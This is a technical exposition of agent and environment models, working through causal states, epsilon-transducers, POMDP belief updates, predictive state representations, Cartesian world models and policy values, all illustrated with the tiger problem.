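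The causal states are unifilar, meaning that the current state, the input and the output together determine the next state. If two histories are in the same class, the agent responds alike to every future that follows them, including those that begin with a particular action and observation. When that action and observation are added to both histories, the agent must still respond alike to whatever comes next, so the longer histories also share a class. An observer who knows the current state can therefore keep track of it indefinitely by watching the inputs and outputs.

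Barnett and Crutchfield prove that the causal states predict the outputs as well as the complete history does, so no other way of sorting histories predicts them better. To prove that the causal states are also minimal, they consider any rival classification that predicts equally well. If one of the rival's classes mixed histories from two causal states, its predictions would average two different sets of probabilities. Averaging loses information, so the rival would predict less well than the causal states, which contradicts the assumption. Each of the rival's classes must therefore lie inside a single causal state, which means the rival can subdivide causal states but not combine them. Apart from exceptions of total probability zero, the causal states are the only classification that is both fully predictive and as small as possible.

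In the tiger controller, for example, an observer might treat leads of 0 and +1 as one state. If the next growl came from the left, this observer could give only a probability that the agent would open the right-hand door, whereas an observer who distinguished all five states would know whether it would.

Barnett and Crutchfield measure size by the entropy of the states, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed on average to identify the current state. The entropy depends on what the agent observes. If every growl came from the left, the controller would cycle through 0, +1 and +2 and spend a third of its time in each, so the entropy would be $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. In the tiger problem, the second growl after a fresh start comes from the same side as the first with probability 0.745. The controller then spends 36% of its time at lead 0, 18% at each of +1 and −1, and just under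 14% at each of +2 and −2, so the entropy is about 2.21 bits. The maximum for five states is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits.

These theorems assume that the channel's behaviour doesn't change over time and that the signals extend infinitely far into the past. An agent switched on at a known moment has finite histories. The same sorting procedure can be used on those, but it may produce extra states that the agent passes through only near the start. The tiger controller has no such states, because it returns to its starting state after opening either door.

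### Many machines for the same policy

Infinitely many other machines carry out the two-growl policy. For example, we can give the controller a counter that records how many doors it has opened and resets to zero after every tenth door. This machine has fifty states and behaves exactly as before. Replacing ten with any other number gives another machine. The machine that stores its whole history is an extreme case of the same kind.

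A machine can also differ from the epsilon-transducer by making its random choices early. Suppose the earlier agent, which opens one door at random and the other on the next step, repeats this pattern forever. The epsilon-transducer for this policy has three states: the agent is about to choose, has just opened the left-hand door, or has just opened the right-hand one. Another machine could make the random choice one step earlier and store the result, so that its state would contain the next action before anything in the history revealed it. Each sequence of actions has the same probability under both machines.

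The epsilon-transducer is minimal only among machines whose state can be worked out from the history. A machine whose state holds more than the history reveals can have fewer states. The agent with a faulty ear runs on five states, but an observer who hears the true growls and sees the agent's actions can't tell exactly which of the five it is in. The observer can know only which true growls have come since the lead was last certain to be zero: none, one from the left, one from the right, two from the left, two from the right, or one from each side. These six cases lead to different predictions, so the epsilon-transducer has six states.

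Rosas and colleagues apply this freedom to models of the environment. They consider an engineer who wants to test an AI system in a simulated world before releasing it. The engineer can use any simulation that produces signals with the right probabilities in response to the system's actions, even if its internal states don't resemble the real world, so the choice can depend on the purpose. The epsilon-transducer shows the most that the system could learn about its environment. Other simulations run backwards in time, which helps to trace the causes of a bad outcome. The engineer may be able to save memory by letting the "probabilities" of the hidden states be negative, as long as the visible signals still have the right probabilities, but then the states are hard to interpret. Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single model is best for every purpose.

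The same freedom limits what anyone can infer about an agent's internal workings from its actions, which is also a problem when judging an unknown machine.

### The states of the environment, the agent and the joint process

The sorting procedure works for any channel, so it can also be used on the environment. Baltieri and colleagues use it on all three of the objects they distinguish:

- **Environment channel:** two histories belong together if they give the same probabilities for future observations under every possible stream of future actions.
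- **Agent channel:** two histories belong together if they give the same probabilities for future actions under every possible stream of future observations.
- **Joint process:** two histories belong together if they give the same probabilities for the future interaction as this agent and this environment will actually carry it out.

All three definitions sort the same histories into classes, but they can produce very different numbers of classes. Baltieri and colleagues show this with their example of the hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, and the other leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent receives a reading of the bit that is wrong with a fixed probability below one half. We can set this probability at 0.15 to match the tiger's growls.

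The agent has three internal states. In the first, it resets the bit. In the second, it holds the bit, then moves to the third state if the next reading is 1 or returns to the first if it is 0. In the third, it holds the bit again and returns to the first state whatever the reading.

The environment channel has infinitely many causal states. Someone free to choose any actions could hold the bit for ever and collect readings. Every reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by $0.85/0.15 \approx 5.67$, and every reading of 0 divides them by the same number. If we start from even odds and make $n$ readings, of which $k$ are 1, the odds are

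$$\left(\frac{0.85}{0.15}\right)^{2k-n}.$$

The exponent can be any whole number, so there are infinitely many possible odds. Each gives a different probability that the next reading will be 1 if the bit does not change, so histories with different odds belong to different classes.

The agent channel has three causal states, which are the agent's three internal states. The first can't be merged with either of the others because only the first leads immediately to a reset. The second and third can't be merged because, after a reading of 1, the second leads to another hold while the third leads to a reset.

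The joint process has five causal states, because predicting the whole interaction also requires the odds on the bit whenever the agent is about to hold it:

| Situation | Next action | Probability that the bit is 1 | Probability that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to reset | Reset | Makes no difference | 0.5 |
| Before the first hold, last reading 1 | Hold | 0.85 | 0.745 |
| Before the first hold, last reading 0 | Hold | 0.15 | 0.255 |
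| Before the second hold, last readings 1 and 1 | Hold | 0.97 | 0.829 |
| Before the second hold, last readings 0 and 1 | Hold | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent never holds the bit more than twice in a row, so the odds never get further than this before they matter. They move further after the last hold, but the reset then erases them.

Baltieri and colleagues show that the number of pairs of environment and agent states is an upper limit on the number of states of the joint process, provided that the pairs contain enough information to predict the interaction. The joint process can have fewer states than this limit. In this example nine pairs occur, but five of them differ only in the odds just before a reset, so they count as a single state of the joint process.

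The tiger problem follows the same pattern, with listening in place of holding and opening a door in place of resetting. With unlimited listening, the lead can reach any size. At a lead of 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the left, the probability that the next growl comes from the left is 0.5, 0.745, 0.829 or 0.846. It keeps rising towards 0.85 as the lead grows, but never reaches it. Each lead gives a different probability, so the environment channel has a causal state for every whole number, although the environment has only two hidden states, tiger left and tiger right. The gap is much larger than for the faulty ear, where it was between five states and six.

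The two-growl agent always opens a door when the lead reaches two. The lead has five possible values, and its current value is enough to predict the agent's actions. It is also enough to predict the growls, because it determines the odds on the tiger's position. The agent channel and the joint process therefore have the same five causal states.

| Channel | Reset-and-hold example | Tiger problem with the two-growl policy |
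|---|---|---|
| Environment | Infinitely many | Infinitely many |
| Agent | 3 | 5 |
| Joint process | 5 | 5 |

Baltieri and colleagues pair each observation with the action after it. With that indexing, the tiger agent would have the Mealy machine's four states, while the number of states in their own example would stay at three.

A five-state model can thus predict every interaction of the two-growl agent without containing any information about a fourth growl after three from the left, because the agent always opens a door after two.

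Baltieri and colleagues make this limit explicit by defining a restricted model of the environment, which covers only actions that the agent might take. Given any other action, the model returns a failure symbol and stays in a failure state. They prove that the joint process fully determines this restricted model, which has at most one more state than the joint process, whereas the unrestricted model has no such bound. The restricted model has six states in their example and six in the tiger problem, where they are the five leads and the failure state.

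Baltieri and colleagues conclude that researchers who find a summary of the past inside a trained neural network should first ask which of the three channels it describes. A summary that is enough to predict what the environment will do under any action may not be enough to predict what the system itself will do, and vice versa.

### The policy and its memory update as one function

Wilson's two functions, $\pi$ and $U$, contain some redundancy, because $U$ has to specify a next state for every combination of state, action and observation, including actions the agent never takes in that state. For the five-state tiger controller this makes $5 \times 3 \times 2 = 30$ entries, but the agent takes only one action in each state, so only ten entries affect its behaviour. Each of the other twenty can have any of five values, so $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, versions of $U$ describe the same agent.

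Wilson removes the redundancy by combining the two functions into one. It takes an internal state and an observation, and returns the next internal state and an action:

$$w(m, o) = \big(U(m, \pi(m), o),\; \pi(m)\big).$$

Such a function looks as if it receives the observation before it produces the action, although the observation is the environment's reply to that action. Wilson makes sense of this with an idea from the foundations of physics. Suppose that in a given step the environment answers each action $a$ with the observation $f(a)$. Write $w^A(m, o)$ for the action that $w$ returns. Agent and environment fit together only if the observation satisfies

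$$o = f\big(w^A(m, o)\big).$$

A function $w$ is a process function if this equation has exactly one solution for every internal state and every environment reply $f$.

The condition rules out any action that depends on the observation it is about to cause. Suppose that in some state $w$ returned "open right" for a left growl and "open left" for a right growl. If the environment answered "open right" with a left growl and "open left" with a right growl, both growls would solve the equation, and nothing would determine which one occurs. If the replies were reversed, neither growl would solve it, which is a version of the paradox in which a time traveller prevents their own journey. The action must therefore depend on the internal state alone, as it does in a Moore machine. Wilson thus derives the order of events within a step from the requirement of a unique solution instead of assuming it.

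Wilson then proves that process functions and deterministic agents correspond one to one. Two pairs $(\pi, U)$ count as the same agent if, in every deterministic POMDP and from every starting point, one step leads to the same reward, environment state and internal state. All 95 trillion versions of the tiger controller therefore correspond to a single process function.

This notion of sameness is stricter than the one behind causal states because it also compares internal states. The five-state controller and the fifty-state version with the door counter act alike, but they correspond to different process functions. Combining the policy and its update therefore doesn't remove the need to sort histories. The theorem also covers only deterministic agents and environments, so the tiger's random growls don't fit directly. A modeller could include them by writing the results of all future coin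 tosses into the environment's starting state, which Wilson allows to be random.

For a single agent, the result mostly gives a cleaner description. It adds more when there are several agents, because physicists already have rules for combining process functions, and Wilson extends these to policies. With these rules, one can specify in a function's type that the agents keep separate memories, or that no agent's action affects what the others observe in the same step. The rules also allow policies in which no agent acts first. In one known example, three agents have actions and observations that are each 0 or 1. Agent 1 emits a 1 exactly when agent 3 observes 1 and agent 2 observes 0, agent 2 when agent 1 observes 1 and agent 3 observes 0, and agent 3 when agent 2 observes 1 and agent 1 observes 0. Every action depends on what the other agents observe in the same step, but there is always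 exactly one consistent outcome as long as each agent's observation depends only on its own action. For instance, if each observation repeats the agent's own action, all the actions and observations must be 0.

A later conference abstract, Wilson's *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2026), compares this strategy with ordinary ones in a game where agents do well if they can guess one another's inputs. The first rounds earn nothing, and every later round offers the same reward. Agents that keep separate memories and act in a definite order can earn at most three quarters of the total, whereas the circular strategy earns all of it. Agents that act in order but share a memory could also earn the full amount, by recording the inputs during the unrewarded rounds. Ordinary computers couldn't run the circular strategy as it stands, because each agent would have to wait for the other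 two before acting. Its advantage is mathematical for now, though Wilson hopes the same framework will help define agents that process quantum information.

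## Describing the environment as a POMDP and tracking a belief

The environment channel of the tiger problem has infinitely many causal states, although the tiger can be in only two places. A POMDP describes the same environment using those two places and the probabilities linking them to what the agent does and hears. The agent then has to work out from its history how likely the tiger is to be in each place.

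### The items of a POMDP

Kaelbling and colleagues define a POMDP by six items. In a notation that fits the earlier sections, they are:

- a finite set $\mathcal{S}$ of hidden states;
- a finite set $\mathcal{A}$ of actions;
- a finite set $\mathcal{O}$ of observations;
- the transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that the environment moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
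- the observation probabilities $Z(o \mid s', a)$, the chance that the agent observes $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$;
- the rewards $R(s, a)$, the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

A complete problem also needs a starting distribution $b_0$ over the hidden states and, if it has no last step, a discount factor $\gamma$.

In the tiger problem, $\mathcal{S}$ contains "tiger left" and "tiger right", and $b_0$ gives each a probability of 0.5. Listening leaves the state unchanged, so $T(s \mid s, \text{listen}) = 1$, and $Z$ is 0.85 for a growl from the tiger's side. When the agent opens either door, all the values of $T$ and $Z$ are 0.5. The rewards $R$ are the ones already given, and we can set $\gamma$ to 0.95.

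Authors disagree about what the observation depends on. Kaelbling and colleagues use the action and the new state. They note that it could also depend on the old state, and that enlarging the set of hidden states converts such a model to theirs. Each state in the larger set pairs the state before the action with the state after it. The tiger problem doesn't need this conversion, because listening doesn't move the tiger and the growl heard after opening a door carries no information. It would need it if the agent could see what was behind the door it opened, since that depends on where the tiger was before it moved.

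In the section *Partially Observable Decision Processes* of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth let the observation depend only on the state. The two-state tiger problem doesn't fit this definition because, when the tiger is on the left, the agent hears an informative growl after listening but an uninformative one after opening a door. The problem fits if the hidden state also includes whether the agent has just listened, which makes four states.

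Poole and Mackworth also let the reward depend on the old state, the action and the new state. Averaging this reward over the new states, weighted by transition probability, gives $R(s, a)$ without changing any expected total. But a modeller can't just replace the old state with the new one in the reward function. If the reward for opening a door depended on where the tiger went next, opening either door would earn −45 on average, whatever the agent had heard.

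### Deriving the belief update

The agent's belief is the probability of each hidden state given the history, $b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$. Suppose the agent has belief $b$, takes action $a$ and then observes $o$. Before the observation arrives, the probability that the environment has moved to $s'$ is

$$\hat b(s') = \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

Bayes' rule multiplies this by the probability of the observation in state $s'$ and divides by the overall probability of the observation:

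$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s', a)\, \hat b(s')}{P(o \mid b, a)}, \qquad P(o \mid b, a) = \sum_{s''} Z(o \mid s'', a)\, \hat b(s'').$$

The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1. It is also the probability the agent assigned to the latest observation before receiving it, which will matter when the model is wrong.

The policy doesn't appear in these formulas. The agent chooses its action from the history, possibly with some randomness, so once we know the history, the choice gives no further evidence about the hidden state. Two agents with different policies but the same history have the same belief.

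An example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows both steps. An agent stands in a corridor of four squares, with a goal on the third. It can move east or west, and can see only whether it is at the goal. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. At first the agent is equally likely to be on square 1, 2 or 4. If it moves east, the probabilities for the four squares become 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. It doesn't see the goal, which rules out square 3. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If the agent moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, the probabilities become 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736.

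In an earlier version by Cassandra and colleagues, moves never fail, and the same two moves leave the agent certain that it is on square 4. When moves can fail, the agent can't rule out any of the three ordinary squares until it sees the goal.

### Beliefs about the tiger

When the agent listens, the tiger stays put, so $\hat b = b$. After one growl from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left is

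$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85.$$

A second growl from the left raises the belief to $0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225) \approx 0.970$. If the second growl comes from the right, the two terms in the denominator are equal, and the belief returns to 0.5.

The pattern is easier to see in odds. Dividing the update for "tiger left" by the update for "tiger right" cancels the denominators, so each growl from the left multiplies the odds by $0.85/0.15$ and each growl from the right divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition:

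$$\ln \frac{b(\text{left})}{b(\text{right})} = (\text{lead}) \times \ln \frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.735 \times (\text{lead}).$$

The log-odds are therefore 1.735 times the lead, which the two-growl controller counts without using probabilities. Opening a door sets $\hat b$ to 0.5, and the growl that follows does not change it. The controller likewise restarts its count when it opens a door.

| Lead to the left | Log-odds | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door now |
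|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 1.735 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 3.469 | 0.970 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 5.204 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

The last column shows why the agent can't rely only on the most probable state. Opening the right-hand door is a bad bet after one growl and a good one after two, even though "tiger left" is the best guess both times. Kaelbling and colleagues make a similar point against planning systems that mark each fact as true, false or unknown. Someone who is fairly sure of the combination to a lock may sensibly try it before looking it up, but a system that marks the combination as "unknown" can't represent being fairly sure.

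### Why the belief is enough

The belief is a sufficient statistic of the history, which means that nothing else in the history helps to predict what the environment will do. To prove this, take two histories that lead to the same belief $b$, and let the agent take the same action $a$ after each. The probability of the next observation is

$$P(o \mid h, a) = \sum_{s'} Z(o \mid s', a) \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s),$$

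and the expected reward is $\sum_s b(s) R(s, a)$. Both depend on the history only through $b$. If the same observation then follows, the update gives the same new belief in both cases, because it uses only $b$, $a$ and $o$. The argument applies again at the next step, and so on for as long as the interaction lasts.

It follows that an agent loses no reward by choosing its actions from its belief. Let $\pi$ be any policy on histories, however elaborate, and define a policy $\sigma$ on beliefs that copies its average behaviour:

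$$\sigma_t(a \mid b) = P_\pi(a_t = a \mid b_t = b).$$

An agent following $\sigma$ with belief $b$ at step $t$ takes each action with the same probability as an agent following $\pi$ with that belief at that step. Both agents start with $b_0$. Suppose that at step $t$ they have the same chance of holding each belief. By the definition of $\sigma$, they also have the same chance of each combination of belief and action. That combination determines the expected reward and the probabilities of the next belief. So their expected rewards at step $t$ are equal, and at step $t+1$ they have the same chance of holding each belief. By induction this holds at every step, so the two policies have the same expected total reward under any discount factor.

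For example, suppose an agent hears one growl from each side and opens the door on the side of the first growl. The two orders are equally likely and both leave a belief of 0.5, so $\sigma$ opens each door with probability 0.5. Both agents have an expected reward of −45 from the door they open, but the belief doesn't predict which door the first agent will choose.

The copy may act at random and may treat the same belief differently at different steps. An agent needs neither randomness nor a rule that changes over time when its future is endless and discounted. Kaelbling and colleagues explain, for problems without hidden states, that such an agent always has the same expected time remaining, so it has no reason to change its rule as time passes. The result carries over to hidden states because the belief itself has the Markov property, and the agent can always see its own belief and treat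 it as the state. Cassandra and colleagues credit the Markov property of beliefs to Åström's 1965 paper.

### What the update takes for granted

The proof treats $T$, $Z$ and $b_0$ as facts about the world. The agent is therefore like Alexei, the video-game player in Demski and Garrabrant's example, rather than Emmy. It knows from $T$ how every action affects the environment in every state. It also has to model the whole environment, because the sum in the update runs over all the hidden states. If a robot's surroundings have thirty features that can each be present or absent, the sum has more than a billion terms. Kaelbling and colleagues list the need to enumerate the states as a weakness of their methods.

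The state space $\mathcal{S}$ does not include the agent's own parts. The model cannot represent a tiger that hits the agent on the head and makes it lose count, because the agent's actions can affect the tiger through $T$, but the tiger can affect the agent only through growls.

The agent also needs a correct model for its expected rewards to be accurate. In a POMDP, the agent uses its belief to evaluate actions. Cassandra and colleagues argue that it can't deliberately convince itself that it is in a good state, because the belief update follows from the true probabilities. If the agent has the wrong probabilities, however, it can be misled without trying to deceive itself. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) distinguishes consistent reasoning from having a correct model. An agent can reason consistently, by updating its beliefs with Bayes' rule, even when its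 model does not match the environment.

### How a wrong model shows up

Suppose the agent in the tiger problem hears the growl from the correct side only 65% of the time but assumes 85%. After two growls from the left, it believes with probability 0.970 that the tiger is on the left, but the correct probability is $0.65^2 / (0.65^2 + 0.35^2) \approx 0.775$. It expects to gain 6.7 by opening the right-hand door, but on average it loses 14.7.

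The error shows in the agent's forecasts even if the agent never learns what was behind the doors. After a fresh start, it assigns probability 0.745 to the first two growls agreeing, but the true probability is 0.545. In 200 fresh starts, it would expect about 149 agreements, give or take about six, but would hear about 109.

The belief update can fail if the agent's model gives some observations zero probability. Suppose the model assumes that growls always come from the tiger's side. One growl from the left then makes the agent certain that the tiger is on the left, and a growl from the right now has zero probability. If the agent hears one anyway, the update requires dividing zero by zero.

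A missing hidden state is harder to notice. Suppose there is sometimes no tiger, only a loudspeaker that growls from either side at random. The agent's belief must still divide a total probability of 1 between "tiger left" and "tiger right". If it hears 11 growls from the left and 9 from the right, its belief in "tiger left" is 0.970, the same as after only two growls, both from the left. Yet the probability that one side leads by exactly two after 20 growls is only about 0.001 with a tiger, compared with 0.32 with the loudspeaker.

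The belief is a sufficient statistic only for questions posed within the model, so an agent that stores only its belief discards any evidence that the model is wrong. To check its model, the agent has to store something more, such as a running total of the log probabilities it forecast for the observations it received, which it can compare with the total it would expect if the model were right.

The modeller can also include this doubt in the model by adding hidden states. If the agent starts with a 1% belief in the loudspeaker, the same 20 growls raise that belief to about 74%. The modeller can handle uncertainty about the growls' reliability in the same way, using four hidden states, one for each combination of the tiger's side and a reliability of 0.65 or 0.85. Adding states only helps with errors the modeller has thought of.

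### POMDPs and transducers

*Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* calls the POMDP "possibly the most general representation" for single-agent planning under uncertainty, because it allows for uncertainty about both the effects of actions and the current state. We can test how general it is by comparing it with the transducer, which Rosas and colleagues use to describe environments. A transducer has one rule, $\kappa(s', o \mid s, a)$, that gives the next state and the observation together. Biehl and Virgo also use a rule of this form.

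Every POMDP is a transducer, with $\kappa(s', o \mid s, a) = T(s' \mid s, a)\, Z(o \mid s', a)$. Every transducer can also be turned into a POMDP by adding the last observation to the hidden state. This addition may be needed because a transducer's observation can depend on both the old state and the new one, while $Z$ depends only on the new state and the action. For example, suppose an agent draws cards from a pack without putting them back, and the state is the set of cards left. The new set alone doesn't determine which card was drawn last. If each new state is instead a pair $(s', o)$, it determines the observation $o$. A transducer with $n$ states and $k$ observations thus becomes a POMDP with at most $nk$ states.

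Apart from the rewards, then, the two forms cover the same environments. Any environment has a transducer whose state is the whole history, so any environment is also a POMDP if we allow infinitely many hidden states. Calling an environment a POMDP therefore rules out very little until we add specifics, such as that it has two hidden states with known probabilities.

Rosas and colleagues also prove that the beliefs about a transducer's states are the states of another transducer, which produces the same observations in response to the same actions as long as it starts from the right belief. For the tiger problem, we could write a simulator that stores only the number $b$, not the tiger's location. Whenever the agent listens, the simulator would produce a growl from the left with probability $0.15 + 0.7b$ and then update $b$. An agent that received only the growls could not distinguish this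 simulator from one that stored the tiger's location. Its rewards would also be the same on average if the simulator drew them at random according to $b$.

Different beliefs can lead to the same predictions. Suppose a modeller adds the tiger's previous position to the hidden state, although it has no effect on anything. After the agent opens a door, its belief about the previous position depends on what it heard beforehand, but its predictions do not. Rosas and colleagues show that merging beliefs with the same predictions produces the epsilon-transducer, whichever hidden states the modeller began with. In the original tiger problem, no beliefs can be merged because each lead gives a different prediction.

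Two hidden states can thus produce infinitely many beliefs. Rosas and colleagues give an example in which many hidden states produce far fewer beliefs. A robot handles a pack of 13 cards but sees only the colour of the top one. It can shuffle the pack or move the top card to the bottom. The pack has $13!$ orders, or about 6.2 billion, but Rosas and colleagues say that the robot needs to track only how many red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly $13^2$ states. These counts are enough on the first pass through the pack. After that, the colours repeat in the same order, so the robot should remember their order as well. This raises the number of states to at most $2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{13} = 16{,}382$, still a tiny fraction of the number of orders.

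### Predictions in place of hidden states

A predictive state representation describes the environment without hidden states. Its state is a set of probabilities of future observations, given future actions. Rosas and colleagues credit the idea to Littman and Sutton (2001) and to Singh and colleagues (2004). They identify it with the sorting of histories that produces the epsilon-transducer.

The tiger problem needs only one such number. Let $p$ be the probability that the next growl will come from the left if the agent listens. Since $p = 0.15 + 0.7b$, the agent can recover $b$ from $p$, and the two carry the same information. Substituting this into the belief update gives a rule for $p$ alone:

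$$p' = 1 - \frac{0.1275}{p} \ \text{ after a left growl}, \qquad p' = \frac{0.1275}{1 - p} \ \text{ after a right growl}.$$

Two growls from the left raise $p$ from 0.5 to 0.745 and then to 0.829. Opening a door resets it to 0.5. Every quantity in the rule, including the constant 0.1275, refers to growls rather than to a tiger. The constant is the probability that the first two growls after a fresh start come from the left and then from the right, so a listener could estimate it by counting how often this happens.

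With more hidden states, the agent needs more predictions, but never more than the number of values needed to specify its belief. The probability of any future sequence of observations is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief, so with $n$ hidden states, $n - 1$ well-chosen predictions determine all the others.

The main advantage is that the agent can check a prediction about growls against what it later hears, whereas it never observes a hidden state. The drawback in this problem is that the agent can't learn the value of opening a door from growls alone. The expected reward for opening the right-hand door is $110b - 100$, or about $157p - 124$, but to know this the agent must have been told the formula or have observed its rewards.

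### Cartesian world models

A POMDP defines what counts as success but leaves out the agent's internal state. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a LessWrong post, removes the reward and discount factor and adds a set of internal states, so the model has four kinds of object: environmental states $E$, observations $O$, internal states $I$ and actions $A$. Four maps connect them. At each step, "decide" uses the agent's internal state to select an action, "execute" gives the next environmental state, "observe" gives an observation, and "orient" uses the observation and the old internal state to produce a new one. "Decide" belongs to the agent and is not part of the world model. The post calls the model Cartesian because it assumes a sharp boundary between agent and environment.

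The agent's goal is a separate utility function, which can attach to any of the four kinds of object or to a combination of them:

| Utility attaches to | Example in the post | Possible version in the tiger problem |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental states | An agent that maximises the number of paperclips | Wants the tiger to be on the left |
| Observations | An agent that builds itself a perfect virtual reality | Wants to hear growls from the left |
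| Internal states | An agent that wants only to be happy | Wants to be certain where the tiger is |
| Actions | An agent that wants only to twitch | Wants to listen |

The agents in the first two rows of the tiger column would both keep listening while the tiger seemed to be on the left, and open a door to move the tiger whenever it seemed to be on the right. The agents in the last two rows would both listen forever. The original tiger problem has a mixed utility because its rewards depend on the environmental state and the action together.

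The post shows how to rewrite any POMDP in this form. The hidden states become the environmental states, the internal states are all possible beliefs, "orient" is the belief update, and the utility at step $t$ is $R(s, a)\gamma^t$. The belief update uses the last action, but "orient" takes only the observation and the old internal state as inputs. If "decide" is deterministic, the old internal state determines the last action, so these inputs are enough. Otherwise the observation has to include the action.

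Conversely, the post argues that some Cartesian world models have no equivalent POMDP. An agent in a POMDP maps beliefs to actions. There are infinitely many beliefs, so "agents optimal in a POMDP have infinite internal states", whereas a Cartesian world model may have finitely many.

The tiger problem is a counterexample if we read this as a claim about what an optimal agent must contain. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the two-growl policy is optimal for an agent that starts with no information, and the five-state controller carries it out. If an agent following this policy calculates its belief at every step, that belief still takes only five values: 0.030, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.970. The claim is true only of the set on which the policy is defined, which contains every number from 0 to 1.

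The post calls the argument "basically a technicality" and suggests that one might divide the beliefs into groups that correspond to a finite set of internal states. Cassandra and colleagues had already done this for several problems in the 1990s. In one of them, an agent has to find the corner of a four-by-four grid whose other squares all look the same. The optimal controller alternates between two states, moving down in one and right in the other, and the agent holds a different belief each time it returns to the same state.

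Such a grouping doesn't always exist. Kaelbling and colleagues distinguish POMDPs whose optimal policies have a finite description of this kind from those we can only hope to solve approximately. They also know of no way to bound the size of the best controller from the size of the problem. When they reduced the reliability of the growls in the tiger problem from 0.85 to 0.65, there were still two hidden states, but the agent had to wait for a lead of five.

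## Computing values and finding an optimal policy

The two-growl agent could instead open a door sooner or wait for more evidence. To compare policies, a designer gives each one a value, the expected discounted sum of its future rewards. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.95, a reward $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $0.95^k$. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the expected total would be the same if every reward counted in full but the run had a 5% chance of ending at each step. The agent therefore acts as if its run will last 20 steps on average.

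### Value at a history, at a belief and at a pair of states

The most general definition attaches a value to every history:

$$V^\pi(h_t) = E\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) \;\Big|\; h_t\right].$$

The expectation averages over the hidden state, the future observations and any random choices the agent makes. It exists for any policy, but there are infinitely many histories to evaluate.

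A controller, which has finitely many internal states, needs only a finite list of values. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, use the fact that the controller's internal state and the environment's hidden state together have the Markov property. We can therefore define $V(m, s)$, the value when the controller is in internal state $m$ and the environment is in hidden state $s$. For a deterministic controller with action rule $\pi$ and update rule $U$, and with $a = \pi(m)$,

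$$V(m, s) = R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a) \sum_{o} Z(o \mid s', a)\, V\big(U(m, a, o),\, s'\big).$$

The equations, one for each pair, are linear because the policy is fixed and nothing has to be maximised. If $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between pairs and $R$ is the list of immediate rewards, the solution is $V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} R$, which exists and is unique whenever $\gamma$ is below 1. *Sparse Stochastic Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (2012) gives the corresponding equations for controllers that choose their actions and next states at random. These equations differ only in that they also average over those choices.

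The agent can't see $s$, so the value it can expect is an average over its belief. If a history $h$ leaves the controller in state $m$ and the agent with belief $b$, then

$$V^\pi(h) = \sum_s b(s)\, V(m, s).$$

The two sides agree because $b(s)$ is the probability of $s$ given $h$, and $h$ affects later rewards only through $m$ and $s$. If the belief determines $m$, as it does for the two-growl agent starting from an even belief, we can drop $m$ and write the value as $V^\pi(b)$. If two histories lead to the same belief but different internal states, their values may differ, in which case the policy has no single value at that belief.

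### Five policies for the tiger problem

The value of some policies can be computed with one equation. An agent that opens a door at every step without listening has an expected reward of −45 per step, so its value is $-45 / (1 - 0.95) = -900$. An agent that always listens receives −1 per step, so its value is $-1 / (1 - 0.95) = -20$.

Now suppose the agent listens once, opens the door opposite the growl, and starts again. Its opening earns −6.5 on average, one step late, and after two steps it is back where it began:

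$$V = -1 + 0.95 \times (-6.5) + 0.95^2\, V, \qquad V = \frac{-7.175}{0.0975} \approx -73.6.$$

This agent listens before every door and still does worse than one that never opens a door at all.

The two-growl controller has five internal states and the tiger two positions, which makes ten equations. Swapping left and right changes nothing, so five are enough. Write $L$ and $R$ for the tiger's position and $x$ for the value at lead 0, which is the same for both positions. The equations are

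$$\begin{aligned}
V(+2, L) &= 10 + 0.95x, \\
V(+2, R) &= -100 + 0.95x, \\
V(+1, L) &= -1 + 0.95\,[\,0.85\, V(+2, L) + 0.15x\,], \\
V(+1, R) &= -1 + 0.95\,[\,0.15\, V(+2, R) + 0.85x\,], \\
x &= -1 + 0.95\,[\,0.85\, V(+1, L) + 0.15\, V(+1, R)\,].
\end{aligned}$$

In the last equation, a misleading growl when the tiger is on the left takes the lead to −1, which by symmetry has the same value as a lead of +1 with the tiger on the right. Substituting the first two equations into the next two gives $V(+1, L) = 7.075 + 0.9096x$ and $V(+1, R) = -15.25 + 0.9429x$. The last equation then becomes $x = 2.5399 + 0.8689x$, so $x \approx 19.37$.

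| Internal state | Value if the tiger is left | Value if the tiger is right | Belief in "left" | Value at that belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.37 | 19.37 | 0.5 | 19.37 |
| +1 | 24.70 | 3.01 | 0.85 | 21.44 |
| +2 | 28.40 | −81.60 | 0.970 | 25.08 |

For an agent that waits for a lead of three, the same method gives 16.26.

| Policy | Value from an even belief |
|---|---|
| Open a door at every step | −900 |
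| Open after one growl | −73.6 |
| Always listen | −20 |
| Open at a lead of three | 16.26 |
| Open at a lead of two | 19.37 |

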